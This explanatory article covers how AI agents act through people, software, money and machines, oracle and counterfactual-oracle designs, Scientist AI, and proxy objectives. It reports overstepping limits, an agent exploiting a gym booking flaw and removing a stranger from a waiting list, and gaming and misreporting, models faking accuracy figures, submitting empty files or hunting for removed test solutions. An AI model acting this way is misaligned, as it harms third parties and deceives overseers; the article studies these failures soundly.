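# How AI Systems Act on the World, and Why Researchers Fear Losing Control of Them

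## How an AI system acts on the world

An artificial intelligence (AI) system acts on the world when a program, a payment service, a machine or a person carries out its output. With the first chatbots, it was nearly always a person, who read an answer and decided whether to act on it. AI companies now sell systems that send emails, run code and buy tickets without waiting for anyone to read the output first. Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener asked in the early decades of computing whether people can keep control of machines that act for them. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence that drew on more than 100 experts, attributes the return of this question to recent gains in what AI systems can do.

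### From a model's output to an effect

Most people use "AI" to mean the model, a very large mathematical function that has learned patterns from data. A language model takes in text, and often images, and produces text. It cannot open a web page or charge a card on its own. Ordinary software around the model, which developers often call a scaffold, does that. The scaffold gives the model a list of tools, such as tools for searching for flights, filling in a form or sending a message, with a name and short description for each. When the model outputs a request for a tool in the agreed format, the scaffold runs the tool and returns the result to the model as text.

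Booking a trip is the standard example. Scientific American's *AI Agents with More Autonomy Than Chatbots Are Coming* describes an imagined agent that plans a summer holiday, keeps track of the user's peanut allergy and preference for window seats, and tries another airline when the best flight is full. Suppose a user asks for something simpler, a return flight to Vienna from 12 to 15 May for under €400.

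The scaffold puts the request, the user's saved preferences and the list of tools into one block of text and runs the model on it (observing). The model outputs a request for the flight-search tool with the cities and dates filled in (deciding). The scaffold sends the query to a travel site (acting), adds the results to the end of the text and runs the model again (observing again). This time the output selects the 9:40 flight, but the site returns a notice that it has sold out. The scaffold adds the notice to the text, so the model's next output is a search with a different airline, although no programmer wrote a rule for sold-out flights. After a few more rounds, only the payment remains. The scaffold may or may not pause for the user to confirm it. Then the airline's computer charges the card and issues a ticket, and the loop ends with a message to the user.

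"Deciding" is shorthand for a computation and doesn't imply that the model has a mind. The model also had no direct contact with the airline. Its every effect passed through software that a developer could have written to block it. This is why the same model can be harmless in one product and risky in another. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) argues that rules that cover only the model will miss most of what changes when a developer adds tools.

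An AI agent is a system that plans and takes actions towards a goal, using tools, with little step-by-step human direction. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) defines it in almost the same way. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Scientific American that his field has taken a broader view for decades, treating all systems as agents, some of them very simple. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of products, used a narrower definition. It included 30 products, all of which could reliably make at least three tool calls on their own, work from a high-level request, choose among their tools, and change things on a computer as well as read them.

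Such products' ability to book trips is less certain than their advertising suggests. At the end of 2025, seven of the 30 promoted form-filling, ordering or booking. Bengio and colleagues, using evidence published before December 2025, wrote that agents could not yet plan and book travel because failures accumulate on longer tasks. They and the advertisers may both have been right, if a product could book a simple return flight but failed on a week-long trip with four legs and two hotels. Such judgements also go out of date quickly. The United Nations panel cites a finding that the length of certain software tasks leading systems can complete doubles every four to seven months.

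### Four channels of action

A channel of action is a route from a model's output to an effect, and there are broadly four: people, software, money and machines.

An AI system can act through people without any tools, because it can persuade them with text alone. In experiments, AI-generated text has changed people's beliefs as effectively as text by human writers. A system with tools can also hire people. RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets agents post paid jobs for people. *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) reports that a Hungarian artist who wanted to try the site paid somebody $70 to stand in a Budapest square for two hours in October 2026, with a sign saying an AI had hired them. So far, people seem to use the site mostly to hire one another. Iman YeckehZaare, a researcher at MIT, went through 779 listings and found 676 labeled "human" and only 72 labeled as an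 agent or bot, with no way to verify either label.

Software is the widest of the four channels, and the other three usually begin there. In the products that Staufer and colleagues surveyed for their 2026 index, coding agents edit files and run commands, browser agents click and type on web pages, and office agents update customer records. Six of the 30 products include agents that can start work when an email arrives or a database entry changes, and carry out the task with no person involved.

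RentAHuman also illustrates how an AI system can spend money. According to The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans*, an agent finds a worker through a programming interface, assigns the task and pays in stablecoins, digital tokens whose value tracks an ordinary currency. One listing, in the name of an AI called Symbient, offered $100 for holding a sign in a crowded place. RentAHuman's home page, *Hire humans for any task*, advertises more than 787,000 profiles and payments in escrow, which means that a third party keeps the money until the job is done. The Decoder thought the platform was probably a gimmick, and it may well be, but an agent needs only a wallet and an interface to hire and pay someone this way.

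An AI system's effect on the world is plainest when it controls machines. In a "self-driving" chemistry laboratory, software picks the next experiment, automated equipment runs it, and the measurements go back into the software. This is the same loop an agent follows when it books a flight. The United Nations panel says agents in such laboratories have made materials discovery more than ten times faster.

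An AI system can also combine these channels. For example, an agent without a body can have a parcel collected by posting the job through software and paying a person to do it.

### Capability, access and authority

A system's capability is what it is able to do, its access is what it can reach, and its authority is what somebody has permitted it to do. When the Vienna booking goes well, the three coincide, so they are easy to confuse.

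An AI agent's capability, access and authority don't always go together. An agent may know how to use airline sites but have no card number, so it has the capability to book a flight but lacks access. It may have both the skill and the card when the user asked only for a list of options, in which case it has no authority to buy. Another user may hand over the logins and the booking of an entire family holiday to an agent that confuses dates across time zones. That agent has authority and access but isn't capable enough, and it buys four tickets for the wrong day. A user may also approve a purchase when the airline's site blocks automated visitors, which leaves the agent with authority but no access.

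Cases where an agent has more access than authority deserve the most attention because they are so common. The agent's browser probably has the user's email open in another tab, and the saved card has a limit of perhaps €5,000. The €400 ceiling exists only in the text the model processes, and the bank does not enforce it. A prepaid card loaded with €400 would enforce it, but it is less convenient, and most users will not bother. A less capable model leaves most of the extra access unused. A more capable model with the same logins can use more of it, even though nobody has granted any new access.

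Bengio and colleagues make a related distinction, describing where a system operates in terms of criticality (how much depends on the systems it touches, such as a power grid), access, and permissions, such as authorisation to run code or start a payment. Permissions cover much of what authority means here, but they are often just software settings, and authority also includes what the user said in passing or would have said if asked.

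### What makes an action riskier

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel observe a large difference between an AI adviser that recommends trades and one that executes them for millions of dollars, though the advice may be identical. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, call what separates the two directness of impact, the degree to which a system's actions affect the world with no human in between. They list it as one of four characteristics that raise a system's agency. The others are underspecification (the user states the goal and leaves the method open), goal-directedness (the system behaves as if built for some measurable objective) and long-term planning (later decisions depend on earlier ones, as the hotel dates depend on the flight). A factory robot can work for weeks without an operator and still have no agency in this sense, because it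 does one fixed task in one fixed place.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use a different set of four properties: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Efficacy, the power to cause effects, bears most directly on risk. They grade it by both how much the system can change its surroundings and whether those surroundings are simulated, mediated or physical. In mediated surroundings, the system affects the real world only through people who act on its output.

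The grades run from E.0 to E.5. A system that can only observe gets E.0 wherever it operates. A system with a small, constrained effect in a simulation gets E.1. The grade rises by one for each step in impact, from constrained to intermediate to comprehensive, and by one for each step in surroundings, from simulated to mediated to physical. Only comprehensive control of a physical environment reaches E.5. A self-driving taxi gets E.4, and AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, gets E.1. The grades are meant as rules of thumb, which is sensible, because the booking agent fits none of the three kinds of surroundings. The airline site is live rather than simulated, no person has to act between the agent's output and the purchase, and the agent moves nothing physical. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools, a model from 2024, was placed at E.3 because it worked mainly through people but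 could also operate a computer. The grades handle software and money worst of all the channels, and every product in the *AI Agent Index* acts through software.

They also note that the grades leave out speed, scale and reversibility. Scale is the number of people and things that one action or fault affects. If a travel company runs the same agent for 50,000 customers, a misread date format can cause problems for many of them. Speed matters because correcting a mistake takes time, and a purchase that takes two seconds is complete before anyone has read the screen. Reversibility determines how much a correction can still fix. If an agent books the wrong flight, the customer can get the money back only if the fare is refundable, and an email to the user's employer can't be taken back once somebody has read it.

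Reliability also depends on the number of steps between human checks. Suppose that each step goes right 99 times in 100, independently of the others. The chance that *n* steps in a row all go right is 0.99 to the power *n*, which is about 90% for ten steps, 61% for fifty and 37% for a hundred. The assumption of independence is crude, because the loop lets the system catch some errors, as it did with the sold-out flight, and an early error can spoil everything after it. But more steps still make an error more likely, which explains why a system that seems dependable in short exchanges can be unreliable when left alone for an afternoon.

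Staufer and colleagues found that how often deployed agents stop for a check varies greatly by type of product. They grade autonomy from L1, where the user directs everything, to L5, where the user only watches. Ordinary chat assistants sit at L1 to L3, since they act once and wait for the next message. Browser agents run at L4 or L5. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent asks for approval before a checkout, while Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, carries on by itself once a task has begun. The researchers found a documented way to pause or stop the agent for 20 of the 30 products, but could find none for four that act autonomously. These findings describe the end of 2025 and come from public documents and demonstrations, without tests of the agents' behaviour, so some agents may have a stop control that isn't documented.

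Customers also want fewer checks, because an agent that asks for approval of every click saves them little work. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel accept reduced oversight in exchange for saved work across much of their autonomy scale, but not at the highest level, where a system performs all tasks without oversight. They argue that full autonomy is undesirable unless the system's effects are wholly contained, its capabilities are limited and its alignment is robust.

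### Misuse, malfunction and misalignment

Someone who tells an agent to buy tickets with stolen card numbers is misusing it. The system works as its makers built it, and the user intends the harm. A malfunction is a failure to do what designers and users expected. Bengio and colleagues list a real case in which an AI system cited a reduced fare for bereaved passengers when the airline had no such policy.

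An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals, or uses means, that its designers and users do not want. For example, an agent asked for the cheapest seat to Vienna might claim a student discount for a user who left university twenty years ago. The agent would have lowered the fare without any malfunction, but in a way the user would have refused.

Misuse, malfunction and misalignment can overlap. For example, an outsider can plant text on a web page that an agent then treats as an instruction, which is misuse by the outsider but looks like a malfunction to the user. Bengio and colleagues discuss misalignment under malfunctions, with separate classes for malicious use and for risks that come from wide adoption, such as lost jobs. Malfunction and misalignment are still worth distinguishing because they may respond differently to progress. AI systems generally became more reliable during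 2025, but early evidence from the same period suggested that more capable systems were more likely to exploit flaws in the feedback that trains them. Chan and colleagues insist that a system can have agency in their narrow sense while its developers and operators remain answerable for the results.

Apart from misuse, which is a serious but separate problem, the worry about AI agents has two parts. The first is unintended harm, caused by a malfunction or by misalignment. Getting a date wrong is a small example, but the same kind of fault in a hospital or a bank would be a large one. People can usually notice such harm, stop the system and repair some of the damage. The second is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely difficult or impossible. People could then no longer repair the damage, so experience with smaller failures is a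 poor guide to how bad it would be.

The United Nations panel reports that there is no scientific guarantee that agents will follow instructions, and that cases of agents violating them are accumulating. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, said in a United Nations release (2026) that science cannot currently guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as it grows more capable, either on its own or through malicious users. The lack of a guarantee is weak evidence of danger by itself, since few technologies come with one. But engineers in older fields can at least point to failure rates, while Staufer and colleagues found no published results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents in their index.

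Experts disagree widely about the risk of a lasting loss of control. Some consider it implausible, and others think it could end in human extinction. According to Bengio and colleagues, they disagree because they expect different things of what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave, and where people will choose to deploy them.

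## Whether a system that only answers questions is safer

If the danger lies in acting, the simplest remedy is an AI system that only answers questions. In the Vienna example, it would list the flights and the user would buy the ticket. The system could affect the world only through people, one of the four channels of action. Researchers debated this idea years before language models could make bookings.

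### Oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted advanced AI systems into types he called castes. An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next one, as an agent that buys a single plane ticket does. A sovereign acts on its own to pursue objectives that may be long-range, as an agent that ran a family's travel for years without further orders would. A tool, such as a flight-search page, is a system that its designers did not build to pursue goals. An oracle can be a tool, or it can be a goal-directed system that can act only by answering.

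According to *Superintelligence 15*, Katja Grace's guide to the chapter, Bostrom thought that each caste of AI could more or less emulate the others. For example, someone who asks an oracle what to type next, and types it, is using it as a slow genie. He also thought that how the castes rank in safety was less obvious than it looks, partly because an obedient system leaves so much to the one person who commands it.

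Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for tools in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, an organisation that worked on AI risk. His main example, which *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces, was Google Maps. The program scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes that route can change the settings to see another, and the program has no goal that tricking the driver would serve.

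Karnofsky split the work of such software into two steps. First, the program calculates which action would do best on some measure, such as journey time. Then it either shows the result to a person, which makes it a tool, or carries out the action, which makes it an agent. Programmers can nearly always separate the steps, so he expected that they could build very capable AI as a tool, which would make it far safer and keep most of its usefulness.

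Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Singularity Institute, thought the danger began while the system was working out its answer. In a passage that Grace quotes, he argued that answering a hard question already takes goals, because the system has to plan what to find out, choose from a vast number of possible answers, and perhaps improve its own code. Finding a route requires very little of this and designing a drug would require much more, so Google Maps is weaker evidence for Karnofsky's view than he hoped. Chatbots also differ from Google Maps in their training, because developers reward them for answers that users approve of. LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's nonprofit, warns in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) that this can produce flattery and, at worst, deception.

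### Answers act through the people who follow them

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) starts with an imaginary box that has no leaks. The system inside can affect the world only through its answers, but people read those answers and act on them. The paper's deliberately pessimistic model assumes that the system gets its highest reward for escaping, and that at least one possible answer would eventually lead somebody to release it. Under these assumptions, a capable enough system gives that answer. The model shows that a perfect box does not guarantee containment by itself, but it is little help in estimating how likely an escape is, because a sceptic would dispute both assumptions.

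An answer can also do harm even if the system has no tendency to escape. The essayist Gwern points out in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016, later revised) that a plan's summary may leave out the drawback that matters most to the reader, and that people check less as they come to trust a system. His example is "advanced chess", in which a person and a program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By about 2007, teams were increasingly losing because of human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

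How much a human check helps depends on the question. Anyone can verify the factors of a large number by multiplying them, even if the system that found them is untrustworthy, but there is no similarly quick way to check a twenty-year pension plan. Grace adds that a preview of the plan helps least when the system has people's values slightly wrong, because the preview will then probably omit the detail they would have objected to.

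Honest advice can also hurt someone other than the person who asked for it. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of advice that lets a defender sabotage an attacker first. Limiting the system to answering questions does not determine whether it should help the defender or the attacker.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

Some answers change the facts they describe. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it predicts. If a bank judges a borrower risky and charges a higher interest rate, the higher rate makes default more likely. Traffic forecasts similarly change traffic when drivers act on them.

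The paper's central definition concerns a predictive model with settings θ. Let D(θ) be the data that results when people act on that model's predictions. Settings θ* are performatively stable if no other settings would have a lower average error on D(θ*), so there is no reason to change the model based on the data it brings about. Settings θ* are performatively optimal if their average error on D(θ*) is no higher than the average error of any other settings θ on D(θ). Neither property implies the other.

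Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of failing if a forecaster announces a risk below 20%. If the forecaster announces a risk of 20% or more, depositors rush to withdraw their money and the chance of failure rises to 90%. A forecast of 10% would be wrong because the true risk would then be 5%, and a forecast of 30% would be wrong because the true risk would then be 90%. Only forecasts of 5% and 90% match the risk they produce. Both are accurate and stable, so accuracy alone does not determine whether the forecaster makes the bank likely to survive or likely to fail.

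The starting point may instead decide which forecast the system settles on. A forecaster who begins at 10% and corrects the figure after watching many such banks will move to 5% and stay there. One who begins at 25% will see nine banks in ten fail, move to 90% and stay there, with an excellent record of accuracy. Perdomo and colleagues proved that this kind of retraining settles on a stable point under certain conditions, one of which is that a small change in the model changes the resulting data only a little. The bank example doesn't meet that condition, since raising the forecast from 19.9% to 20% adds 85 percentage points to the risk of failure.

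A reward for precision would break the tie, but it would favour whichever outcome is easier to predict, regardless of what happens to depositors' savings. If each forecast is scored by its squared error, with failure counted as 1 and survival as 0, the average error is 0.0475 for the forecast of 5% and 0.09 for the forecast of 90%, so the forecast that leaves the bank likely to survive scores better. But if a run made failure 99% certain, a forecast of 99% would have an average error of about 0.01, and the best-scoring forecaster would be the one that ruined the bank.

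In other cases no accurate forecast exists. Suppose a regulator rescues any bank whose announced risk of failure is 20% or more, which cuts the true risk to 5%, and the risk is otherwise 30%. Any published forecast will then be wrong. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proposes responding to this problem by choosing at random among several models. In this example, a forecaster could announce just under 20% six times in ten and exactly 20% the other four. The bank would fail 20% of the time overall, so the forecasts would be right on average, although each would be wrong. Even where stable points exist, finding one can be intractable, according to *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026).

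### Why answering systems get connected to tools

A user with an honest and accurate oracle still has a reason to let it act, for example by giving it a bank card. Gwern argues that tools tend to become agents because agents are worth more. If human review takes half the time of each decision, even infinitely fast software can only double the overall speed. People also want results more than advice, just as a driver would rather reach the destination than have good directions to it.

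Gwern also argues that acting makes a system better at answering. A program that has to say which of five treatments works best needs fewer patients if it can assign more of them to the treatments it is still unsure about. An agent can also do whatever a tool does by only answering, so in principle it never has to do worse, provided it has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. This argument is about performance, and an agent that answers as well as a tool may still be much more dangerous.

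Stuart Armstrong reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument in *Tools want to become agents*. If someone asks a tool AI for the best plan that uses the available resources, the AI is one of those resources, so the best plan may well be to let it act.

The market has so far gone the way Gwern expected. Developers have turned chatbots into agents that can make bookings, and companies feel competitive pressure to delegate more to AI. Gwern acknowledged that regulation and fear of rare disasters could slow the shift to agents. His argument is about what people will choose to build, so it doesn't settle whether an oracle would be safe if its owner never turned it into an agent.

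### Counterfactual oracles

Armstrong and O'Rourke designed an oracle that gains nothing from influencing its readers. On most occasions, the operators shut the system down with zero reward before reading its answer. In occasional, random "erasures", nobody sees the answer, and an automated judge waits for the real outcome and rewards the system for accuracy. The scoring rule gives the highest average reward for reporting the true expected value. Since the system is rewarded only for unread answers, its best answer is the expected value of the outcome in a world where nobody reads the answer.

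They tested the idea on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. Each company earned a fixed baseline if nobody saw the forecast, and 70% of the baseline plus 60% of the forecast if it was published. For a company with a baseline of 6, the network learned to predict 6, and publishing that forecast raised the actual profit to 7.8. The network's error fell to zero on unread forecasts but stayed above zero on published ones. Under the same rules, a forecaster retrained on published results would gradually raise its forecast to 10.5, the only forecast that would match the profit it produced.

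A counterfactual oracle puts the bank's risk of failure at 5%, provided that depositors stay calm when they hear no forecast. If a regulator is ready to rescue the bank, the oracle answers 30%, the regulator steps in, and the risk drops to 5%. The published forecast is then wrong, but it was useful because it prompted the rescue. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) makes the general point that people who ask about future risks want self-defeating predictions, which lead someone to prevent the predicted outcome.

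The design makes the oracle much less useful. An automatic judge must be able to measure the outcome, which rules out most open-ended advice. A question about whether a medical treatment works is useful only if somebody tests the treatment even when the answer stays hidden. After an erasure, the user also can't ask a second oracle the same question, because the first oracle's forecast might then take the second one's answer into account. Armstrong and O'Rourke also proposed a low-bandwidth oracle, which can only choose from a list of answers that people consider safe. It is simpler, but people do read its answers, and a "yes" to whether a bank will fail could start a run on the bank.

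### Scientist AI

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, proposed a more ambitious system called Scientist AI, which would explain and predict without pursuing goals. They intended it for scientific research, for building more advanced AI safely, and as a guardrail that estimates the harm an agent's next action might do and blocks the action if the risk is too high.

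*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a system might work. Its training data separates facts from claims. If a web page says that a bank is sound, the data records that a certain person said so on a certain date. The central model, called the Predictor, separately estimates whether the bank is sound. This should teach the Predictor to explain what people write, including their lies and ambitions, without imitating them. Training must also be "consequence-invariant", meaning that no version of the Predictor is ever rewarded for what happened after somebody released its answers.

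In the bank example, the Predictor would treat each possible announcement as an action and estimate its effects. Ordinary code around the Predictor would find that announcing 5% and announcing 90% are both self-confirming, and would choose between them using a written rule that people can audit. Somebody still has to decide that a sound bank is better than a failed one, but at least other people can inspect that decision.

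The safety case puts an upper limit of *C* × *R* on the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor. *R* is the largest share of Predictors that are dangerous at any given level of training error, before training favours some over others, and *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. With invented values of one in a million for *R* and 100 for *C*, the limit would be one in 10,000. Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated false answers, and that *C* is small because nothing in training rewards that coordination. The multiplication is sound, so the dispute is over whether real training would keep both numbers small.

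Their claim does not cover honest mistakes, misuse, malicious queries, interactions between Predictors, or agents built on top of one. They also concede that the Predictor could contain beliefs it cannot put into words, which an audit of its stated reasons would miss.

Scientist AI remains mostly a design. The 2026 safety case gives requirements for separating facts from claims but no finished algorithm. The work on LawZero's research page in November 2026 was mainly theoretical, and the experiment described there used ordinary language models. In July, LawZero (2026) announced that Nvidia had donated computing resources to train and evaluate core components at scale. Even so, Bengio told Fortune that he is now very convinced people can build AI without hidden goals, according to Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026). He accepts that the wrong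 people could misuse even a safe method.

Others doubt that a trustworthy predictor would be enough. *AI Safety* (2026) treats Scientist AI as one component of a larger system that also needs independent verification and operational controls. Cost is another difficulty. Bengio says in TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* that a guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. Someone would therefore have to pay for a second system on the scale of the leading ones, but the leading laboratories still put their money into agents.

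### What confinement buys, and what it costs

Limiting a system to answering questions gives the most protection when one person can check an answer before using it and giving the answer doesn't change the facts. In the example of the flight to Vienna, a wrong date does no harm if the traveller notices it, and at worst it spoils one trip. The protection shrinks as more people follow the same advice or as answers become harder to check. It almost disappears in the bank example, because the announcement itself does the damage and a forecaster needs no tools to make it.

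The loss of usefulness varies just as much. Having to buy the ticket takes the traveller a minute or two. An airline that has to rebook 50,000 passengers after a storm would lose most of the software's benefit if its staff had to approve each change. For work like that, using a predictor to screen an agent's actions is more realistic than replacing the agent with an oracle. But the combined system does act on the world, and its safety depends on the agent and the surrounding code as well as on the predictor's honesty.

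## How a stated goal leads to harm its designers did not intend

An agent needs a goal before it can start work, but people seldom state their goals in full. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, written when the most impressive learning programs played draughts, Wiener (1960) warned that anyone who starts a machine too fast to interrupt had better be sure that its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

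Wiener's plainest example is a bottle factory whose program aims only for maximum output. The machinery works perfectly, but the owner goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that unsellable bottles have piled up. The goal left out whether anyone wanted the bottles, and an off switch couldn't help the owner while he didn't know he should press it. Wiener compared people in this position to a patient whose muscles work but who falls over because he can't feel where his limbs are.

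Wiener worried more about machines that learn. Draughts programs could already beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of practice, using tactics the programmers hadn't foreseen. He expected armies to train similar programs on war games, since real wars would give them too little experience to learn from. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the program could pursue a win on points even if that meant losing the country.

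### Proxy objectives, side effects and reward hacking

A proxy objective is a measurable goal that people give a system in place of what they want. Bottles per day is the factory's proxy for profit, and it is a good one as long as the bottles sell.

A side effect is a change in the world that the stated goal neither requires nor forbids. If the factory pumps so much water that a village's well runs dry, that is a side effect, because the factory's target covers only bottles.

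Reward hacking is scoring well on a stated measure in a way that defeats the measure's purpose. For example, suppose a program that learns by trial and error is rewarded for each bottle a sensor counts leaving a factory line. The program could learn to send the same bottles past the sensor twice, which would double the count without producing more bottles.

These failures need different fixes. A better sensor would stop the double counting but would not help the village. Adding sales to the target would save the owner from bankruptcy, but might empty the well sooner if demand for the bottles were high.

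### When a nearly right goal gives a very bad result

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves that a goal can cover most of what people want and still fail badly at giving them most of it. In the paper's model, people value several qualities of the world, and resources are limited, so past some point more of one quality means less of another. People give a robot a goal that omits at least one of these qualities, and the robot then raises its score on that goal indefinitely, step by step.

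Suppose a travel company has 100 hours of staff time a day. It spends *x* hours selling trips and *y* hours helping customers whose trips have gone wrong. The true value of this work is ln *x* + ln *y*, where ln is the natural logarithm, so each extra hour on either task adds less value than the one before. The company's scheduling software uses only ln *x* as a proxy for this value.

| Hours selling (*x*) | Hours helping (*y*) | Proxy (ln *x*) | True value (ln *x* + ln *y*) |
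|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 3.91 | 7.82 |
| 90 | 10 | 4.50 | 6.80 |
| 99 | 1 | 4.60 | 4.60 |
| 99.99 | 0.01 | 4.61 | about 0 |

The last step raises the proxy by only 0.01 but lowers true value by 4.60, leaving 36 seconds of help a day for customers in trouble. Zero has no special meaning on this scale, so true value can fall below it. Increasing selling to 99.9999 hours would lower true value to about −4.6, and it could keep falling without limit.

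Stronger optimisation makes the omission more harmful because most of the damage comes with the last small gains. At 90 hours of selling, the proxy can rise by only about 0.1 more. A weak optimiser might well stop there because the remaining improvements are too small for it to find. A stronger one finds them and pursues even tiny gains, because its goal doesn't include the harm to customers.

The proof assumes that people want more of every quality and that every quality uses up limited resources. It also assumes that the goal never changes and that the system keeps pushing its score towards the highest possible value. At least one quality that the goal omits must be able to fall very far, as ln *y* can when *y* approaches zero. Finally, lopsided outcomes must be bad, in the sense that any change taken far enough becomes either impossible or undesirable. Under these assumptions, true value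 eventually drops below any given level, whichever qualities the goal includes and however the system searches.

Without these assumptions, optimising the proxy may be harmless or useful. If the company starts with 10 hours of selling and 90 of helping, true value is 6.80, and the software raises it to 7.82 by moving the first 40 hours from helping to selling. If a contract guarantees customers at least 20 hours of help, the worst possible result is 80 hours of selling and 20 of helping, with a true value of 7.38. If true value were *x* + *y*, every split would be worth 100 and the omission would do no harm.

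Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a site that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, variety and the well-being of the community, but put only the first two in the goal, partly because well-being is extremely hard to measure. In their calculation, overall value rose at first, levelled off and then fell quickly. It ended below its starting level whichever two qualities the designers put in the goal.

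The theorem doesn't specify how long "eventually" is, so it can't be used to predict how much harm a particular product will do. Real companies also change their targets when customers complain. The result is best read as a warning against leaving a powerful system alone with a fixed goal.

Adding something to a goal can be as harmful as leaving something out. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that even a small reward for a useful intermediate step can ruin the outcome. Suppose an agent earns 100 points each time it finishes a task, but then needs 1,000 steps to get back into position, so it averages about 0.1 points a step. To encourage progress, its designers also give it 5 points for every step it spends at the halfway stage. Staying there forever now earns about fifty times as much as repeatedly finishing the task, so the highest-scoring agent never finishes it.

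### The gym waiting list

On 10 August 2026, ABC News in Australia reported that an AI agent had taken a stranger off a gym's waiting list. Andrew Bird wanted places in popular classes that filled up fast. He writes in *When my AI agent hacked my gym, Mythos stopped feeling theoretical* that he was tired of refreshing the booking page and gave the job to an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026), the agent found a flaw in the booking system and reserved classes months further ahead than the gym allowed. When Bird asked it to move him up a waiting list, it removed another customer.

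According to the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), the country's cyber security agency, the agent could not put the stranger back. ASD describes the agent's behavior as specification gaming, a broad term for satisfying the literal wording of a goal but not its intention. "Side effect" is more exact here than "reward hacking", because the agent didn't fake its result. It did what the user had asked, but harmed someone the request didn't mention.

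Places on a waiting list are limited, like the travel company's 100 hours. One person can move up only if another moves down or leaves. The request covered only one customer's place, so the effect on everyone else carried no weight.

A more careful request would probably not have prevented this. In *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system*, Engadget wonders how the user could have been more responsible. Few people who want a gym class would think to tell the agent not to hack anything or push people off a list.

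Bird's article says the agent *could* cancel other members' places, while ASD and Axios report that it did. The gym's software was partly at fault because it should have refused the request. The agent found this flaw while trying to do a chore, though an ordinary customer clicking through the booking page would probably never have found it.

### How often current models hack their tests

One gym booking can't show how common such behaviour is. Researchers have better numbers for reward hacking by coding agents, because they can set the task, keep the real check out of the agent's reach and record everything it does.

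In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models data and programming tasks that they could complete honestly or by taking shortcuts. The share of runs in which a model took a shortcut ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. In one run, DeepSeek-R1-Zero was supposed to train a small statistical model and report its accuracy. Instead, it made up plausible accuracy figures and handed in an empty file in place of the trained model, and the submission passed the automatic checks.

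Models hacked more when the tasks took more work. Thaman made a second version of each task with the same shortcuts but a longer honest route, so that honest successes typically took 23 tool calls instead of 12. The rate of hacking rose for all 13 models, to 1.8% for Sonnet 4.5 and 22.3% for R1-Zero. The increase for Sonnet 4.5 alone could be chance, but a rise in all 13 models is unlikely to be. In tasks that ran in sequence, hacking jumped at the fifth step, the first one the agent couldn't check for itself.

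Training seems to matter too. DeepSeek-V3, which hacked in 0.6% of runs, has the same design and initial training data as R1-Zero. R1-Zero's later training relied on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the results it gets. Their later training also differed in other ways, so this comparison is strong evidence about the whole training process but weaker evidence about reinforcement learning alone.

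None of Thaman's models is newer than Opus 4.5. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) tested more recent ones, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3, on 20 difficult tasks from three large open-source software projects. Each model had three tries at each task. Gui had removed the real solutions from the models' environment, so searching for them could not succeed. Nearly every model searched anyway, usually after trying to solve the task itself and getting stuck, and mostly on the hardest problems.

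That finding doesn't show how often models hack in everyday work, because Gui chose the tasks for their difficulty and counted failed attempts as hacking. The mildest behaviour on Gui's scale is also close to what programmers ordinarily do. Still, the finding is evidence that the tendency persists in newer models, and that models still try to find the answer after it has been removed.

Anthropic's own tests include coding problems that have no honest solution, so the right response is to report that the task can't be done. According to *Reward Hacking*, an online digest of the results, Opus 4.6 hacked in 45.0% of these tests and the newer Claude Mythos Preview in 37.5%. These rates are much higher than Thaman's, largely because an honest model has no way to pass. Hacking also makes it harder to measure capability, including how long a task a system can complete, because an undetected hack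 counts as a success.

### Whether understanding people is enough

In "The Monkey's Paw", a story that Wiener retells, a father wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory. Any current language model could explain why the father would not have wanted this. Someone who asks a model for a cheap flight to Vienna doesn't have to spell out the obvious requirements. The old worry about machines following instructions too literally may therefore no longer apply, and a system that can infer what people mean may not need a complete list of what they value.

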